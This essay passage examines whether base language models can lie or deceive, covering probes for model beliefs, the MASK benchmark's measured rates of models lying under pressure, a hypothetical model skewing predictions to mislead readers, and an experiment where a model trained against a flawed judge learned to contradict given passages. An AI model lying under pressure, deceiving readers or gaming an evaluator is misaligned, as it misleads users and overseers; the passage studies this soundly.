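Du and colleagues' experiment shows that the base model uses the direction when it fills in a true-or-false quiz. A better test would compare documents by different kinds of author. Suppose researchers altered a model's activations so that it represented Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the model used this state as a belief, it should write "Sydney" in an encyclopedia article, and when writing as a con man who needs a false answer, it should switch from "Sydney" to another city. These opposite changes would be hard to explain unless the model was predicting what each author would write from a shared record of the facts.

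Even a probe that met all four standards might be detecting what most people say. Researchers have to train probes on uncontroversial statements, and nearly all of those are both true and widely believed. In the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, "true" meant the most frequent answer in the data. They also found that two event mentions in the same real news article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that false *statements* cluster, because such labels usually mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and an honest article can report that a meeting never took place.

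The difference between truth and common opinion matters for honesty, because a model whose internal state marks "a goldfish forgets within seconds" as true is at worst mistaken when it writes this. Keeling and Street also raise the possibility that a probe could succeed by detecting desires that happen to line up with the truth. But nobody has a reason to think that base models have such desires, and the evidence for something close to belief is fairly good on simple matters like capital cities. So the model that writes "Sydney" on the exam may well have an internal state that marks that answer as wrong.

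### Lies under pressure

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to separate dishonesty from ignorance. A wrong answer may come from ignorance, so the benchmark compares a model's statements with its statements elsewhere rather than with the truth.

1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which makes a false statement useful. For example, it might ask for a press release that would read better if a figure were different.
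2. They ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives.
4. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. If the answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied.

Evasive answers, inconsistent beliefs and omissions don't count as lies. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Separating honesty from accuracy therefore seems to work, although the automatic scoring agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

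Researchers could run the same steps on a base model by giving it the opening of the press release, then the opening of a quiz with an answer key, and comparing the two continuations. If the model gave a false figure in the press release and the right one in the quiz, the test would classify it as lying, just as it would if the model wrote the con man's lines well.

The scoring doesn't check for an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues say it is "built into the fabric of the examples", because each one describes a situation in which somebody could use the output to deceive. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that has agreed to help, but when a base model continues the press release, the intention belongs to the simulated press officer. Ren and colleagues also left out obvious role-play because, they say, it may not trigger genuine deceit. If a base model is always role-playing, as Shanahan,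 McDonell and Reynolds suggest, this exclusion would remove every example.

The neutral questions raise a similar difficulty. People asked in a relaxed setting have little reason to say anything other than what they think. But for a base model, a neutral questionnaire is one more document, and it gives the answers of whoever seems to be filling it in. Hofstätter and colleagues tried to avoid relying on unreliable answers by inferring beliefs from choices. In one scenario, Jeff's doctor has told him to eat more potassium, and the model can suggest a banana or an apple. A base model would probably suggest the banana if the adviser in the text seemed competent, and the apple if the text was a comedy about an incompetent dietitian.

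MASK can still show that a base model's error didn't come from ignorance, if the model gives the right figure in the quiz and the wrong one in the press release. It can't show whether the model itself is trying to deceive anyone or only the press officer it is writing as.

### A con man's lie and a pupil's mistake

When the con man in the novel tells the tourist that Sydney is Australia's capital, it is the character who lies, and only within the story. A reader who skipped the narrator's warning might believe him, but we wouldn't accuse a human novelist of deception for that.

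Nobody in the failed exam is lying, since the pupil presumably thinks that Sydney is the capital and has made an honest mistake. Still, this is the closest that ordinary prediction comes to looking like a lie, because the model may have an internal state that marks "Sydney" as wrong, and its output in the encyclopedia contradicts that answer.

A base model can be compared to a historian who is restoring a school exam paper from 1950 with a corner torn off. From the other answers, she works out that the pupil would have written "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, so she fills that in, though she knows the capital is Canberra. "Canberra" would be a true answer to the exam question, but it would make her restoration worse. If a visitor to the archive mistakes the paper for a reference work, he has misled himself. The historian would have deceived him only if she had filled in the corner to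 cause that mistake.

Unlike the historian, a base model can't attach a note saying which words are reconstructed, and its user may not realise that the prompt makes a wrong answer more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues observed that false statements early in a context bias a language model's later predictions. A user who types a quiz with two careless errors may therefore get a wrong answer to the third question, even though the model would have answered a more careful user correctly. This isn't a reason to call the model dishonest, because it predicted the kind of answer that the errors had made more likely.

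### A model with designs on its readers

The case would be different if a model stopped predicting accurately in order to influence its readers. Suppose that 95% of articles like the one in its context continue with "Canberra", and the model's internal states register this, but it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 because readers who believe that Sydney is the capital will holiday there. The model would be intentionally causing a false belief that it doesn't share, which would meet Ward's definition of deception even if its sentences weren't assertions.

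Pretraining works against this distortion wherever it raises the training loss. An accurate prediction for these articles has an average loss of about 0.20, while the distorted one has a loss of about 0.90. Training on the articles would push the logit for "Canberra" up, with an average strength of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 at first, until the distortion disappeared. The model would also gain nothing from the distortion, since changing a reader's holiday plans can't lower its loss.

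Predicting every training document accurately doesn't rule out deception, because a model could still behave differently when its context contained signs of a real reader, if those signs never appeared in training. The loss neither penalises nor rewards behaviour that training never brings out, so a disposition to deceive readers would have to arise as a by-product of something else, and it is hard to say what.

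Training against a judge can give a model a motive for dishonesty that pretraining doesn't. Hofstätter and colleagues built an automatic judge of answers that was reliable except about fruit, where it treated false answers as true and true ones as false. They then fine-tuned several models to satisfy it. When asked whether it was sure that apples are square, one of these models replied that they definitely are. When a passage said that apples have low potassium, the same model answered that apples are known for high potassium, and when the passage said the opposite, it answered that they aren't a good source. It evidently used the passage to work out what to contradict.

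Hofstätter and colleagues argue informally that these falsehoods were intentional, because the model was trained to win the judge's approval. Even if that is right, the model didn't deceive the judge on Ward's definition, because the judge was already wrong about fruit, so the model's behavior was closer to flattery. A later user who believed the model about apples would be a better candidate for a victim of deception, but that user played no part in the training. The experiment shows how easily a judge with a blind spot can teach a model to contradict the information it is given.

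To find deception in a base model, researchers could use a standard that chatbots don't have, which is what real documents say next. Suppose they collect encyclopedia articles that the model hasn't seen, all under the heading "For visitors arriving in Sydney", and nearly all of them name Canberra. If the model predicts these articles well without the heading but switches to "Sydney" with it, then it is mispredicting exactly where tourists will be reading. That alone would prove little, since models make odd errors for many reasons. The suspicion would be much stronger if

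- errors on many subjects all pushed readers towards the same end;
- probes showed that the model's internal states registered the right continuation;
- the errors disappeared when the context made it clear that nobody would act on the text.

Researchers would also have to check the training data. If a tourist board had published thousands of fake articles under that heading, "Sydney" would be an accurate prediction, and the tourist board would be the deceiver.

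### Is the output bullshit?

Some critics accuse language models of bullshit, a charge that doesn't depend on what a model believes. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasts liars, who keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, with bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that this describes a chatbot's falsehoods better than the word "hallucination" does. They call an utterance *soft* bullshit if the speaker is merely indifferent to its truth, and *hard* bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

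A base model is unlikely to produce hard bullshit, which requires an intention about an audience. It might seem an even clearer case of soft bullshit, which requires indifference to truth, because pretraining rewards falsehood wherever the document contains it. But soft bullshit also requires a speaker who ought to care about truth and doesn't. A student who pads out an essay with invented dates is bullshitting because the essay is supposed to be an attempt to get things right, and the student isn't making one. A random text generator doesn't care about truth either, but it would be odd to accuse it of bullshitting. If a base model isn't a speaker, the charge is misplaced there too.

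Frankfurt's contrast also fits base models poorly in another way. His bullshitter ignores the facts, but a model that predicts text well has to take them into account, if only to work out which city the con man must avoid naming. In this respect it is more like Frankfurt's liar, though it does not aim to deceive.

The people who use a base model, however, can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. For example, the owner of a travel website might fill it with sampled articles about small towns and never check whether the towns exist, because visitors click on the advertisements either way. The owner is bullshitting, even though a machine composed the sentences, because the owner presents the articles as information and is indifferent to whether they are true.

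### Questions that ought to agree

In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski uses "honesty", in scare quotes, to mean that users know what they are getting, which doesn't require a speaker. When someone asks a chatbot for a news article from 2030, the result could be an extrapolation from real news, a science fiction cliché, or whatever raters liked during post-training. A base model avoids the last of these, but users still can't easily tell how it has interpreted a prompt. If the user puts a title and a date at the top, the model will make inferences from the layout and even from what the user left out.

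Demski proposes training a model on text with explicit labels, such as the author, the date and the type of publication. The user would then supply some data and a separate query, such as "infer the date" or "infer the text". Training would also require the answers to related queries to fit together as probabilities should. Dating a text and writing a text for a given date are inverse tasks, so Bayes' rule connects them:

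P(text | date) = P(date | text) × P(text) / P(date)

For example, suppose that 2% of the articles a model generates mention fax machines and 1% date from 1990. Suppose also that when the model dates an article that mentions fax machines, it gives 1990 a probability of 10%. By Bayes' rule, 20% of the articles it writes for 1990 should mention them (0.10 × 0.02 / 0.01). If only 5% do, the model has information about 1990 that it uses for dating articles but not for writing them. Demski would regard this gap as a lack of "honesty" and would train the model to close it.

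Other pairs of queries should agree in similar ways. Asking for someone's father, and then for that man's father, should give the same answer as asking for the paternal grandfather. Rewording a query shouldn't change the answer. In a real example from Demski, Claude summarised the style of a relative's emails as clear, concise and professional. When Claude then wrote emails from this summary, they sounded nothing like the originals, in which the writer weighed up options and stated their degree of uncertainty. A coherent model would have produced a summary that made the original emails more likely.

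A commenter on *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* objects that many honest answers can't be inverted. A model given the date 10 January 2026 can work out that it is a Saturday and that the moon is in its last quarter, but nobody could work out the date from "Saturday, last quarter" alone. This doesn't look like a failure of honesty.

The objection fails because Demski asks only that the model's probabilities agree, not that the model recover the original date. The moon reaches its last quarter about every 29.5 days, and about one in seven last quarters falls on a Saturday, so the two coincide about every 207 days, or about 18 times in ten years. If all dates in that period were equally likely beforehand, a coherent model would give 10 January 2026 a probability of about 1 in 18. A model that gave that date a probability of 1, or spread its probability over Tuesdays, would be incoherent.

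A more serious problem is that coherence doesn't guarantee truth. A model trained on a corpus in which nearly everyone is wrong about goldfish could answer every question about them consistently and wrongly. A deceptive model could also be coherent if it distorted all its answers in the same way. And most incoherence in actual models probably comes from a failure to connect pieces of information, which isn't dishonesty in a person either. Demski's "honesty" is closer to the honesty of scales, which have no intentions but reliably show the weight of what is on the pan.

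Separate queries would still remove much of the confusion about the failed exam. If a user gives an ordinary base model the exam and gets "Sydney", that could be the model's best guess about what the pupil wrote or about Australia's capital. With Demski's design, the user could make two queries about the same page, one asking what the pupil wrote next and the other asking which city is the capital. The answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" would be consistent.
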